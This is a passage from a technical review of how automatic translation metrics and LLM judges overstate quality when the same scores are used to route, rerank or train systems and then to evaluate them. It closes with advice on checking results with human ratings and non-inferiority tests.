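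The WMT25 results are similar. Kocmi and colleagues sorted the scores for each paragraph into ten bands and looked for large disagreements between five metrics. In about 11,000 cases, CometKiwi and xCOMET gave the lowest and highest bands of the five, in either order. CometKiwi and MetricX did so in about 10,700 cases. By these measures, MetricX is hardly more distant from CometKiwi than other COMET metrics are.

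Metrics can agree because they both measure quality, not only because they share errors, so these numbers don't contradict the more reassuring result from Kovacs and colleagues, in which selecting with CometKiwi barely changed MetricX scores. They do show that choosing a metric from another developer doesn't guarantee independence. Whether the metric uses a reference translation may matter as much as who developed it.

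### When competition rankings changed

The WMT competitions test the same question on whole systems, which are ranked first automatically and then by humans. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Unbabel-Tower70B, the Tower system that decoded with COMET, came first in the automatic ranking in all 11 language pairs. In the human evaluation it won in eight, one fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

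The organisers' explanation is that they ranked systems with COMET, the same metric Tower had used to choose its translations. More precisely, according to Pombal and colleagues, the automatic ranking averaged CometKiwi and MetricX. CometKiwi is related to COMET, but MetricX comes from another developer, and Tower still came first everywhere. Tower was also a very good system, and human evaluators confirmed most of its wins.

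In 2025 the organisers widened the automatic ranking to three kinds of metric. For most language pairs, it combined MetricX and xCOMET with references, CometKiwi without them, and two LLM judges that used the GEMBA prompt. Kocmi and colleagues included the judges partly to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank, but some participants, including Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers, had already used GEMBA as a training reward. Shy-hunyuan-MT and several other systems ranked lower in the human ranking than in the automatic one, and at least some of those others had used metrics for training or reranking.

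Overlap between the reward and the ranking may not explain every case. For English–Maasai, the organisers considered the learned metrics unreliable and ranked systems only by chrF++, a variant of chrF that was not among Shy-hunyuan-MT's known rewards. The system still ranked first on chrF++ but sixth with human raters. This is weak evidence, though, because even the professional translation scored below 10 out of 100 and the raters agreed poorly.

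The WMT26 organisers made a third public reversal unlikely by planning to publish no preliminary automatic ranking and to have people rate every system except obvious outliers. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the resulting findings under the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale", so the human evaluation evidently went ahead.

### Correcting the interfering metric

Instead of relying on one outside metric, Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the interfering metric's scores with a method called MINTADJUST. For the Tower system at WMT24, it worked as follows:

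1. Take translations that COMET did not choose, in this case Tower's greedy translations, and score them with COMET, chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
2. Train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other four scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
3. Score the competing systems' translations with the four other metrics, and use the predicted COMET scores in place of the real ones.

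The method predicts a translation's COMET score from the scores of four other metrics and needs no human ratings. If COMET picked a translation only because of its own error, the other metrics should give that translation ordinary scores, and the predicted score should be ordinary too. But if MetricX and xCOMET overrate the same translation as COMET, the prediction will probably be too high as well. Pombal and colleagues accept that the four scores are biased, but hope that using several metrics dilutes the bias.

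They judged the result by soft pairwise accuracy, which compares a metric's confidence that one system is better than another with that of human raters. For each pair of systems, the accuracy is 1 − |p_h − p_m|, where p_h and p_m are the p-values from human and metric scores for the hypothesis that the first system is better. They averaged this over all pairs that included the Tower system, and separately over its pairs with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three strong rivals.

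| Scored with | All pairs | Strong rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, the interfering metric | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| WMT24 automatic ranking method | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

MINTADJUST's improvement on COMET was effectively zero (0.0001) over all pairs. Against strong rivals it was 0.0071, and about three fifths of that came from a single language pair, Japanese–Chinese. Some language pairs changed much more than the overall average, with accuracy rising from 0.548 to 0.602 for English–Japanese and falling from 0.814 to 0.715 for English–Ukrainian.

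Other versions did better. One, trained on all the other systems' translations with only reference-based metrics as inputs, scored 0.8656 over all pairs. But it was the best of 18 combinations on the test data, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated.

No other single metric beat COMET, although COMET had chosen Tower's translations. In 8 of the 11 language pairs, COMET, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX had the same accuracy against strong rivals to four decimal places, probably because all four rated Tower as better with near certainty. For English–Japanese, all four had an accuracy of only 0.30 despite this near certainty, so replacing COMET with MetricX would have changed nothing.

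That comparison can't show whether COMET's choices caused the shared mistake, because all four metrics might also have overrated Tower's greedy translations. Either way, the consequence is the same for an evaluator who wants to know which system is better.

### Mistakes that metrics share

Some of these common errors are known. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether estimators mark down long translations that contain no mistakes. The test used high-quality human translations of documents from English into ten languages, divided into segments of one or two sentences. The estimators scored the first segment alone, then the first two together, and so on up to five. Adding a correct sentence should not lower a quality score, but all six estimators gave five segments a lower average score than one in every language.

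On a 100-point scale, CometKiwi's scores fell by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the language, and reference-free MetricX-24's fell by 4.0 to 8.0. One minor error lowers a score by 4 points, so MetricX scored a flawless five-segment passage as if it had one or two minor errors. Estimators based on large language models had the same problem, and the scores from one fell by up to 13.5 points. Giving the metrics a reference reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

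Zhang and colleagues traced the problem in MetricX to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors, so the model learned to associate length with mistakes. Using a larger model did not reliably help, but adjusting for length during training largely removed the effect. CometKiwi has the same problem, possibly because both models were trained on the same pool of WMT ratings, but Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause only in MetricX.

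They also tested wordiness separately, using 1,759 pairs of translations. Each pair translated the same text at different lengths, and two professional annotators had judged both versions equally good. An unbiased metric would prefer the shorter version half the time. For translations into English, CometKiwi preferred it 60.4% of the time, xCOMET 53.5% and MetricX 51.9%. For translations from English, MetricX preferred it most often, at 56.4%, and CometKiwi was almost neutral. An LLM judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash instead preferred the longer version in nearly 60% of cases.

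Gender is another source of shared error. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio et al., 2024) tested 11 estimators on pairs of translations that differed only in grammatical gender. For example, one English sentence says that Tymoshenko worked as an "academic", which needs a masculine or feminine form in Italian unless the translator rephrases it. When the English sentence didn't specify the person's gender, most estimators scored the masculine version significantly higher. Most also scored gender-neutral versions below gendered ones. MetricX came closest to treating the two genders equally.

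The estimators made mistakes even when the English stated the gender. The 2022 CometKiwi did not score the correct form higher in 11% of cases, and this happened 1.7 times as often for women as for men. For the larger of two MetricX models, the figures were 12% and 1.19 times. The largest CometKiwi did slightly worse for men.

### Wasted deferrals and inflated averages

As with the unfamiliar name earlier, errors like these inflate a cascade's score only where they differ between the two models' translations, but shared errors cause a separate problem. Suppose there are 100 sentences, 50 short and 50 long. In each group, the large model is better on 25 sentences, where its translation deserves 80 points and the small model's deserves 70. On the other 25, both translations deserve 80. The cascade sends the large model the 50 sentences whose small-model translations score lowest.

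| Estimator's error | Sentences deferred | True average | Estimator's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the 50 the small model translates worse | 80 | 80 |
| 7.5 too high on short sentences and 7.5 too low on long ones, for both models | the 50 long ones | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| The same, but only for the small model | the 50 long ones | 77.5 | 81.25 |

When the error affects both models equally, the cascade sends only long sentences to the large model, and half of those calls don't improve the translation. Quality is no better than with random deferral. But the average score is accurate, because the estimator underrates the large model's translations by the same amount as the small-model translations they replace.

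When the error affects only the small model, the cascade makes the same decisions and has the same true quality. But it now replaces underrated translations with fairly scored ones and keeps the overrated short ones, so its average score rises to 81.25. This is above the large model's 80, although the cascade's true quality is 2.5 points lower.

A second metric without the length error would correctly give this cascade 77.5. One with half the error would give about 79.4, and one with all of it would give 81.25 again. A metric that instead favors wordy translations, as some LLM judges seem to, would make the cascade look worse than it is. In the row where both models share the error, all of these metrics would give 77.5, and none would show the wasted calls.

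The penalty for long passages is probably mostly shared by the two models, since they translate the same source. In the WMT24 English test data, which Farinhas and colleagues used, speech passages average about six sentences and social media passages between one and two. CometKiwi may therefore send too many speech passages to the large model. But human raters found speech the hardest domain, so sending those passages there could still be sensible. The bias toward concise wording is more likely to affect the models differently, if one tends to write longer translations than the other.

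Uneven language coverage can waste deferrals in the same way. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) used nine evaluators to score professional translations in 41,412 directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, CometKiwi averaged only 0.33 and MetricX 0.62. Scores tended to be much higher when an evaluator officially supported the target language. If a translation service applied one CometKiwi cut-off to all its languages, it would probably send most sentences in poorly supported languages to the large model, however good the small model's translations were. Farinhas and colleagues avoided this by running the cascade separately for each language pair.

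Suppose the small model writes the feminine form of "academic", and the estimator's preference for masculine forms pushes the score below the cut-off, so the sentence goes to the large model. If the large model also writes the feminine form, the cascade runs a second translation without any gain. If it writes the masculine form, the score rises although the translation is no better. Zaranis and colleagues found that feminine translations failed quality thresholds more often than equally valid masculine ones, and a cascade's cut-off is such a threshold.

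An error can also favour one model on nearly every sentence. At WMT25, systems translating from English into Egyptian Arabic often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human raters gave the top four systems in the automatic ranking 3.7 or less out of 100, but gave GPT-4.1, which ranked much lower, 77.0. The automatic ranking used five metrics, including two that used reference translations and two LLM judges whose prompt named the target language.

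A small model and a large one can rank close together on automatic metrics but receive very different human scores. Kocmi and colleagues report human scores of 3.7 for CommandR7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, and 74.0 for CommandA, a 111-billion-parameter model from the same company. The two were only three places apart on the automatic ranking's scale. If a cascade combined them, the metrics behind that ranking would probably overrate almost every translation the cascade kept from the smaller model, and switching from one of those metrics to another would not reveal how much quality had been lost.

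## What changes when a router is trained on the metric or judge that later scores it?

A router that sees only the input can't benefit from a metric's random error in scoring one translation, but training it on that metric's scores can teach it the systematic errors in them. Testing it with the same metric then rewards it for having learned those errors.

Luo and colleagues trained and tested RouteLMT, a translation router, on scores from the same metric, XCOMET-XXL, using the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter models mentioned earlier.

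### What RouteLMT learns to predict

Let m_S and m_L be the two models' metric scores on an input, and let z be 1 if the router sends the input to the large model and 0 otherwise. With E for the average over inputs, the system's average score is

E[(1 − z)m_S + z·m_L] = E[m_S] + E[z(m_L − m_S)]

Routing can't change the first term. If the large model may answer at most a share η of the inputs, the best policy sends it the share η with the largest gain, g = m_L − m_S.

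A router has to predict that gain without seeing either translation. In RouteLMT, the small translation model processes the source sentence and the translation instruction. Before it generates anything, a small added layer converts the model's internal state into a predicted gain ĝ. Training on about 98,000 examples reduces the average of (ĝ − g)².

Under this training objective, the best prediction is the average metric gain over all the inputs that the router can't tell apart. That average has two parts. One is a, the average true gain, and the other is b, the average difference between the metric's errors on the two models' outputs. Unpredictable errors cancel out in the average, but b remains. If a and b are independent and normally distributed across inputs, then a router that makes the best possible predictions owes this share of its apparent advantage over random deferral to metric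 error:

Var(b) / (Var(a) + Var(b))

More training data brings the router's predictions closer to a + b, not to a.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the router can inherit the metric's biases, and one of their examples suggests how. The reference translation of a short Chinese sentence is "I can say whatever I want." The small model's translation, "I like to say whatever I want to say," scored 93.52, while the large model's, "I like to speak my mind," scored 57.19. They count this as a real loss because the meaning shifts. It does shift slightly, but 36 points seems a harsh penalty. If XCOMET-XXL regularly gives idiomatic paraphrases lower scores, and the large model writes more of them, the router will learn not to send conversational sentences to the large model.

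### Results when the large model gets 30% of sentences

Luo and colleagues compared several routing rules by the average gain in XCOMET-XXL on the sentences sent to the large model. Multiplying by 0.3 gives the gain for the whole system. The last column compares that with the large model's average advantage over all sentences, estimated at 5.83 from random deferral.

| Sentences sent to the large model | Gain on those sentences | Gain for the whole system | Share of the large model's advantage |
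|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.83 | 1.75 | 30% |
| Longest | 9.35 | 2.81 | 48% |
| Lowest predicted small-model score | 11.77 | 3.53 | 61% |
| Highest predicted gain (RouteLMT) | 12.13 | 3.64 | 62% |
| Lowest actual small-model score (quality oracle) | 16.73 | 5.02 | 86% |
| Highest actual gain (gain oracle) | 19.48 | 5.84 | 100% |

RouteLMT gained about twice as much per call to the large model as random deferral did. Most of that came from predicting where the small model would score badly. Training the router to predict the gain instead added only 0.36 points, and it did slightly worse on a separate test of colloquial text (8.87 against 8.92).

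Without retraining, RouteLMT also gained nearly twice as much as random deferral on medical and colloquial text, so what it had learned carried over to new domains. But XCOMET-XXL scored those tests too, and any biases RouteLMT had learned from the metric could also have carried over.

The paper reports no human ratings and no scores from a second metric. Its plots of system quality have an axis labelled "COMET", but the ranges fit the XCOMET-XXL gains, so the plots probably show XCOMET-XXL too. These results don't separate a from b, so we can't tell from them how much of the 12.13 is metric error.

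### Why both oracles reuse the metric's errors

Luo and colleagues call the scores behind the two oracles "true" quality and "true" gain. They conclude from the gap between RouteLMT and the gain oracle that there is substantial room for improvement. But both oracles route with the same scores used to evaluate them, so they also select for error in those scores, as the human oracle did in the cascade study.

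The gain oracle benefits when XCOMET-XXL overrates the large model's translation or underrates the small model's. The quality oracle uses only the small model's score, so it benefits only when that score is too low.

Suppose, for illustration, that gains are roughly normal and that half of the variance in measured gain is metric error, independent of the true gain. The top 30% of a normal distribution average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain oracle's 13.65-point lead over random deferral implies a standard deviation of about 11.8 in measured gain. The sentences chosen by the gain oracle would then have a true average gain of about 12.7 points, not 19.48. Even a router that knew the true quality of every translation would reach only about 15.5, so much of the apparent room for improvement over RouteLMT's 12.13 would not exist.

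The practical ceiling is lower still, because some of the true gain can't be predicted from the source sentence. The large model might misread an abbreviation that it usually gets right. In one of the paper's examples, it expanded "WA" to Western Australia in a headline about jails, when the writer meant Washington State.

### A check that scores exactly as well as the oracle

About 8% of the sentences that RouteLMT sent to the large model scored at least five XCOMET-XXL points lower than they would have with the small model. To prevent such losses, Luo and colleagues combined the predicted gain with a check on the small model's quality, while still sending 30% of sentences to the large model.

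The first version of the check predicts the small model's translation quality from the source sentence. It left the rate of severe losses at 8.19% and barely changed the average gain, from 12.13 to 12.24. In the second version, the small model translates the sentence, then a quality scorer rates the result. This version lowered the rate of severe losses to 5.69% and raised the average gain to 16.73.

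That matches the quality oracle's result to two decimal places. Luo and colleagues don't name the scorer, but the most likely explanation is that it was XCOMET-XXL, the evaluation metric. They set the check's cut-off at the 30% quantile, and the budget was also 30%. If only the lowest-scoring 30% of small-model translations can go to the large model, they use up the whole budget and the predicted gain no longer affects the choice. With XCOMET-XXL as the scorer, those would be the same sentences the quality oracle chooses. A different scorer would choose somewhat different sentences and would be unlikely to match the oracle so closely.

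The first check produced 12.24, which doesn't fit. If it had worked the same way as the second, it should have produced 11.77, the result of routing on predicted quality alone. The two checks may have worked differently, so this remains an inference.

If it is right, the rise from 12.13 to 16.73 comes from seeing the evaluation scores in advance, and a live system couldn't reproduce it because those scores require a human reference translation. The fall in severe losses would also be partly automatic. A severe loss requires the large model's translation to score at least five points below the small model's, which is less likely when the system selects inputs because the small model's translation scored low.

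A deployable version would need a reference-free estimator and would have the costs of a cascade.

### Hybrid LLM and a second opinion from GPT-4

Researchers often use the same automatic score to train and evaluate routers for general language models. In an early example, *Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) trained a router to predict whether a small model's answer would be at least as good as a large one's. Both the training labels and the main results measured quality with BART score, which is based on the probabilities that the language model BART assigns to a text.

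When the router sent 40% of queries to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 instead of the 13-billion one, BART score fell by 0.2% or less. The drop was small partly because the two models scored similarly to begin with. In another test, sending about 97% of queries to the 7B model lowered the score by about 1.5%, so sending 40% at random might have lowered it by around 0.6%. With the 13B Llama 2 as the small model and GPT-3.5-turbo as the large one, routing 40% of queries to the small model lowered the score by 2.9% to 3.5%.

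Ding and colleagues then had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10, without retraining the router. They also measured how closely the two metrics correlated on the gap between the models' answers to each query. For three pairs of models, the correlations were 0.46, 0.38 and 0.26. For the first pair, sending 40% of queries to the small model lowered the GPT-4 score by up to 2.1%. The router did worse on GPT-4's ratings as the correlation fell.

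Comparing gaps is a better check than comparing scores, because an error common to both models' answers cancels out. Even where the paper calls the correlation high, the two metrics shared only about a fifth of the variance in gaps, so some of what the router learned was probably specific to BART score. But the decline can't be read as a measure of inflation, because the three pairs also differ in how far apart the models are, which makes routing easier or harder under any metric, and GPT-4 makes errors of its own.

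Ding and colleagues recommend checking how well BART score correlates with human ratings on a small sample before using it as a training label. They didn't do this themselves. They compared BART score with human judgement on only five answers to a single question, about where an aircraft was built.

### Why routers' results are hard to compare

Later work has not settled on a common measure. A table in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) lists the quality lost by several well-known routers, but it reports one router's loss in BART score, another's in the score of a reward model called ArmoRM, and a third's as a percentage of GPT-4's performance. A 1% loss on one of these scales is not necessarily equivalent to a 1% loss on another.

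The type of scoring might also affect the savings. *RouteLLM* (2024) reports that routers trained on human preferences between models' answers cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on MT Bench, where an LLM judge grades open-ended answers, while keeping 95% of GPT-4's quality. On two tests with answer keys, they cut costs by factors of only 1.41 and 1.49, while keeping 92% and 87% of the quality. The judge may not explain this difference, because the tests also contain very different questions, and a router can save more where the small model is often good enough.

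Developers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people. *ECVL-Router* (Tang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that chooses between models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o both labeled the router's training data and scored its results. Five experts rated 200 of the answers that GPT-4o scored, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's scores at above 0.85.

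That agreement is good, but it covers answers of all kinds, and a judge can get a high correlation by separating good answers from hopeless ones. Routing depends on the difference between two models' answers to the same question. That difference is usually smaller, so the judge's errors account for more of the measured difference. A correlation computed on these differences, as in *Hybrid LLM*, would be more informative.

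### What happened when researchers changed the judge

The best test of a shared judge is in *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its router, Chain-of-Route, chooses among five Qwen3 models at each turn of a conversation. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated every reply from 1 to 10, and Xue and colleagues used these ratings both to train the routers and to score the test conversations. They chose DeepSeek-V3.1 from four candidate judges because its ratings agreed best with people's, with a correlation of 0.84 on 500 replies, each rated by three annotators.

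Since a router might exploit one judge's preferences, they repeated the experiment with separate judges. They relabelled the training data with one judge, retrained all the routers on the new labels, and scored the results with a judge from another company. The table shows the cost of matching the strongest model's quality, as a fraction of a maximum cost. This is equivalent to a break-even rate, but measured in money instead of the share of inputs.

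| Training judge | Test judge | Strongest rival router | Chain-of-Route | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.761 | 0.642 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.746 | 0.608 | 18% |

Chain-of-Route stayed ahead, and a third router stayed last in every case. Xue and colleagues say that the relative gaps held too. That is roughly right, but Chain-of-Route's lead over the strongest rival, measured on a summary of the whole quality-cost curve, shrank a little both times, from 0.04 with one judge to 0.026 and 0.033 with two. This is fairly strong evidence that Chain-of-Route doesn't win mainly by learning one judge's quirks.

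This experiment is weaker evidence about how much a shared judge inflates results. Xue and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3.1 when they separated the two jobs, so either change could explain the differences. They could have distinguished the two explanations by also having Claude do both jobs. If Chain-of-Route had then needed a cost of, say, 0.60 instead of 0.642, the difference would show the advantage of being tested by the judge that supplied the labels.

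A ranking also can't reveal a bias that all the routers share. They learned from the same labels, so they could all have learned the same errors and kept their order. When Claude did the scoring, the cost of matching the strongest model rose for all three routers, by 3% for two of them and 9% for Chain-of-Route. Slightly inflated original results would produce this pattern, but so could an ordinary difference between judges. As with translation metrics, two judges from different companies may still share errors.

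### A check by human raters

In one study, *RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), people rated the output of a metric-trained router. Its training labels for customer-service replies came partly from BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference using a language model's representation of the words. Guo, Wu and Yiu write that BERTScore exaggerates differences in quality but ranks the models correctly, and that the resulting labels agree with human judgement 84% to 87% of the time.

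Three annotators compared the system's replies with those of GPT-4-Turbo, the largest model available to it. They preferred the routed reply in 8% of cases and GPT-4-Turbo's in 27%, and called the rest ties. For financial summaries, the figures were 11% and 24%. The abstract reports that 74.5% of routed outputs "match or exceed" the large model's quality. This is accurate but doesn't show that the large model won more than twice as often as it lost.

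BERTScore also fell on the customer-service replies, from 72.4 to 69.7, so the decline was visible in the metric. It's impossible to tell whether BERTScore understated the decline, because its scale isn't comparable with that of the human ratings. The system also retrained its smaller models and could pass uncertain answers to larger ones, so the human ratings reflect those steps as well as the router.

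### Judge scores compared with answer keys

Multiple-choice tests give a cleaner comparison because they have an answer key. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, ran four models from Google's Gemma 4 family on about 52,000 questions and had an LLM judge grade every answer. On two of the tests, MedQA (medical questions) and MMLU (many academic subjects), they also checked the chosen letter against the key. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge marked fully correct and the percentage that matched the key.

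| Test | Scored by | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | judge | 38.1 | 88.8 | 50.7 |
| MedQA | answer key | 42.9 | 83.3 | 40.4 |
| MMLU | judge | 42.4 | 58.3 | 15.9 |
| MMLU | answer key | 53.2 | 82.1 | 28.9 |

The judge overstated the value of the largest model by about 10 points on MedQA and understated it by 13 on MMLU. On MedQA, it scored the smallest model too low and the largest too high. Garg and Sagtani think it rewarded confident, well-organised medical prose even when the final answer letter was wrong. On MMLU, it scored both models too low, but the largest by more than twice as much as the smallest.

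These gains compare one model answering every question with another model doing the same. No router has selected anything, so the errors come from a preference for one model's answers, not from inflation caused by selection. That preference would distort the results of random routing too.

### How far truncated answers and a related judge explain the errors

The experiment limited answers to 256 tokens on MMLU and 512 on MedQA, which cut off 65% of MMLU answers and 57% of MedQA answers. A judge told to reserve full marks for complete answers may reasonably withhold them from a truncated answer, even if it already gives the right letter. The token limit therefore probably caused some of the 13-point error on MMLU, and a judge reading complete answers might do much better.

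Truncation can't be the only explanation, though. Averaged over the four models, the judge gave full marks to about 66% of MedQA answers. If 57% of all MedQA answers were truncated, at least a fifth of them were truncated and still got full marks.

The answer-key figures leave out answers in which the software couldn't find a letter. On MMLU, that was 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest model's. But these omissions don't change the direction of the judge's errors. If every missing MMLU answer from the smallest model were right and every one from the largest were wrong, the largest model's gain would still be 18.7 points, more than the judge's 15.9. The opposite assumption on MedQA gives a gain of 42.7 points, well below the judge's 50.7.

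The judge, the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, was also one of the four candidates, so it graded its own answers. The figures show little sign that it favored them. Compared with the answer key, it overrated its own answers by 5.9 points on MedQA and the largest model's by 5.5, and it underrated both by similar amounts on MMLU. The gains in the table don't involve its own answers anyway. However, all four candidates are Gemma models, so a general preference for the style of the larger ones would be hard to detect.

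Scores for another family suggest that the judge can rank models badly. It gave full marks to 65.5% of MMLU answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58.3% of those from the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, although the Gemma model answered 82.1% correctly according to the answer key. Garg and Sagtani give no answer-key result for the Llama model, but it would be surprising if it were the better of the two. It may have scored higher because its answers were shorter and fitted the limit.

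### What a router would learn from such a judge

Suppose half of a system's questions resemble MedQA and half resemble MMLU, and the largest model has capacity for half of the questions. A router trained on the judge's scores can recognise only a question's topic. It will send every medical question to the largest model, because the judge puts the gain there at 50.7 points instead of 15.9. The table shows the system's gain over using only the smallest model, scored against the answer key.

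| Routing | Gain by judge | Gain by answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| All medical questions | 25.4 | 20.2 |
| Advantage of the trained router | 8.7 | 2.9 |

With random routing, the judge understates the gain only slightly, because its opposite errors on the two tests nearly cancel. With the trained router, it overstates the gain by about 5 points, because the router sends the largest model only the kind of question on which the judge overrates that model. Two thirds of the router's apparent advantage over random routing is judge error. As with a cascade, a held-out test set wouldn't reveal the problem.

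The router still makes the right decision here, because the medical questions also have the larger gain when scored by the answer key. If the judge had been a little more generous on MedQA and the true gains had been reversed, a router trained the same way would have sent the wrong half of the questions.

Garg and Sagtani trained routers on the judge's scores and found that these routers sent almost everything to the smallest model. They attribute part of the problem to the judge's errors on MMLU, but those errors can't have affected the training, which used only general instructions from Alpaca, a dataset with no answer key. Their control experiments point to a simpler cause, an imbalance in the training data. The smallest model was the correct choice in 79% of the training examples, and a router fed random numbers instead of real features also sent almost everything to it.

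An alternative is to leave the large model out of the test. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* that a system's overall accuracy can be high because the large model is strong, not because the router is good. They measure how well a router separates the questions the small model gets right from those it gets wrong. The result is then unaffected if a judge overrates the large model's answers, but the judge's errors on the small model's answers still affect it. A router also gets full credit for identifying questions that the large model would get wrong as well.

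## How should a system that routes on a metric be evaluated?

Human ratings are the best check on a cascade, and they can be inexpensive. Farinhas and colleagues paid their translators about $20 an hour, so 1,000 ratings in one language pair cost roughly $240 to $280. It is harder to decide which inputs to rate, how large a loss to tolerate, and what the metric scores can add.

### Report four scores side by side

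A developer should score the same outputs with the routing metric, a related metric, an unrelated metric and human raters. These scores use different units, so the developer can compare them by expressing the routed system's gain over the small model on each scale as a share of the large model's gain on that scale.

The table does this for the earlier worked example at a deferral rate of 50%. The related metric's errors correlate with the routing metric's at 0.5, and the unrelated metric's errors don't correlate with them.

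| System | Routing metric | Related metric | Unrelated metric | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deferral | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cascade | 130% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Large model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bias is the gap between the routing metric and the human ratings, which is 60 percentage points here. The gap between the routing metric and the related metric reflects only the errors that the two metrics don't share, so a small gap there isn't evidence that the bias is small. Farinhas and colleagues reported versions of the last three columns but not the first.

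Real unrelated metrics are less reliable than the one in the table. In the reranking study by Tan and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model choosing among 1,024 English–Chinese candidates scored 27.4 on chrF++, while a 7-billion-parameter model that translated once scored 29.7. The smaller model did better on MetricX. For English–Japanese, the larger model again scored higher on chrF++, but the human raters did not prefer it. However, chrF++ correctly penalised the English–Icelandic output that was in the wrong language. Without the human ratings, it would have been hard to tell when chrF++ was reliable.

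When questions have known answers, an answer key can replace the human raters. Garg and Sagtani recommend reporting a judge's scores, the matches with the key, and how often the two disagree. The software that finds the answer in a model's output also needs checking. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only that software, and one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

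### Rate the inputs where the systems differ

A cascade can differ from the large model only on kept inputs, and from the small model only on deferred ones. With q_S and q_L as the quality of the two models' translations,

cascade − large model = (1 − η) × average of (q_S − q_L) over kept inputs

cascade − small model = η × average of (q_L − q_S) over deferred inputs

A developer can therefore use every rating on kept inputs to find out whether the cascade is as good as the large model. At η = 0.5, an average loss of 1 point on those inputs is an average loss of 0.5 points across all inputs.

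Raters should judge both models' translations of the same source texts. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) estimated that, across six WMT datasets, rating the two systems on different source texts increased the variance of the comparison by an average of between 16% and 181%.

Ratings of kept inputs remain useful if the developer later raises the deferral rate, because the inputs kept at 60% deferral are all among those kept at 50%. The developer can't use them to tell whether a lower rate or another estimator would work, or whether the cascade beats random deferral. That would require rating both models' outputs on a random sample, as in the cascade study. This takes more ratings for a single comparison, but the developer can reuse them to evaluate every routing rule at every rate.

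A compromise is to sample kept inputs more heavily and then weight each rating to correct for the imbalance. This works only if the developer knows each input's chance of being sampled. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample with known probabilities because a judge's error rates can depend on the outputs it scores. An error rate measured on one system may therefore be wrong for another.

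Correcting for a judge's errors can give the wrong accuracy for a cascade. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's average score using the rates at which it recognises right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a small model is right 70% of the time. A cascade keeps only the small model's answers that the judge accepts, so the judge's score for them is 100%. The standard correction turns that into (1 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 117% correct, when the true figure is 87.5%. It fails because it uses error rates for all the small model's answers, while the judge has accepted every kept answer, right or wrong.

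### Test for non-inferiority

As the cascade study showed, a test may find no significant difference because it has too few ratings. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the cascade is worse than the large model by at least a stated margin, and the cascade passes only if the ratings provide strong enough evidence against this. The developer computes a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the quality loss and checks that it is below the margin.

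Here is an invented example. The developer will accept a loss of up to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the cascade defers half its inputs. The margin on kept inputs is then 0.5/0.5 = 1 point. Across those inputs, the difference between the two models' ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points. The developer tests at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of passing if the cascade is truly as good as the large model. Under Singh's sample-size formula, the number of kept inputs needed is

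n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 10 / 1)² ≈ 618.3

which rounds up to 619. In a random sample, only half the inputs would be kept ones, so the developer would need about 1,237. At the cascade study's pace and pay, rating both translations would cost $300 to $350 for the kept inputs or $590 to $690 for the random ones.

The numbers fall quickly as the deferral rate rises, because there are fewer inputs on which the systems can differ.

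| Deferral rate | Margin on kept inputs | Kept inputs needed | Random inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 1,212 | 1,732 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 619 | 1,237 |
| 70% | 1.67 | 223 | 742 |

These numbers may be too low. If the cascade is 0.25 points worse than the large model, which is still within the margin, the number of kept inputs needed at η = 0.5 rises from 619 to 2,474. The standard deviation could also be larger than assumed. In *Contrastive ESA*, outputs on the same screen differ by 14.7 points on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 18 if the differences are roughly normal. That alone would raise the 619 to about 2,000. A small pilot before the main study can give a better estimate of the standard deviation.

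Singh's formula also works when answers are scored against an answer key. The standard deviation then depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. If that happens on 30% of kept questions, it takes 1,160 kept questions to show that a cascade that defers half its inputs loses less than 2 percentage points.

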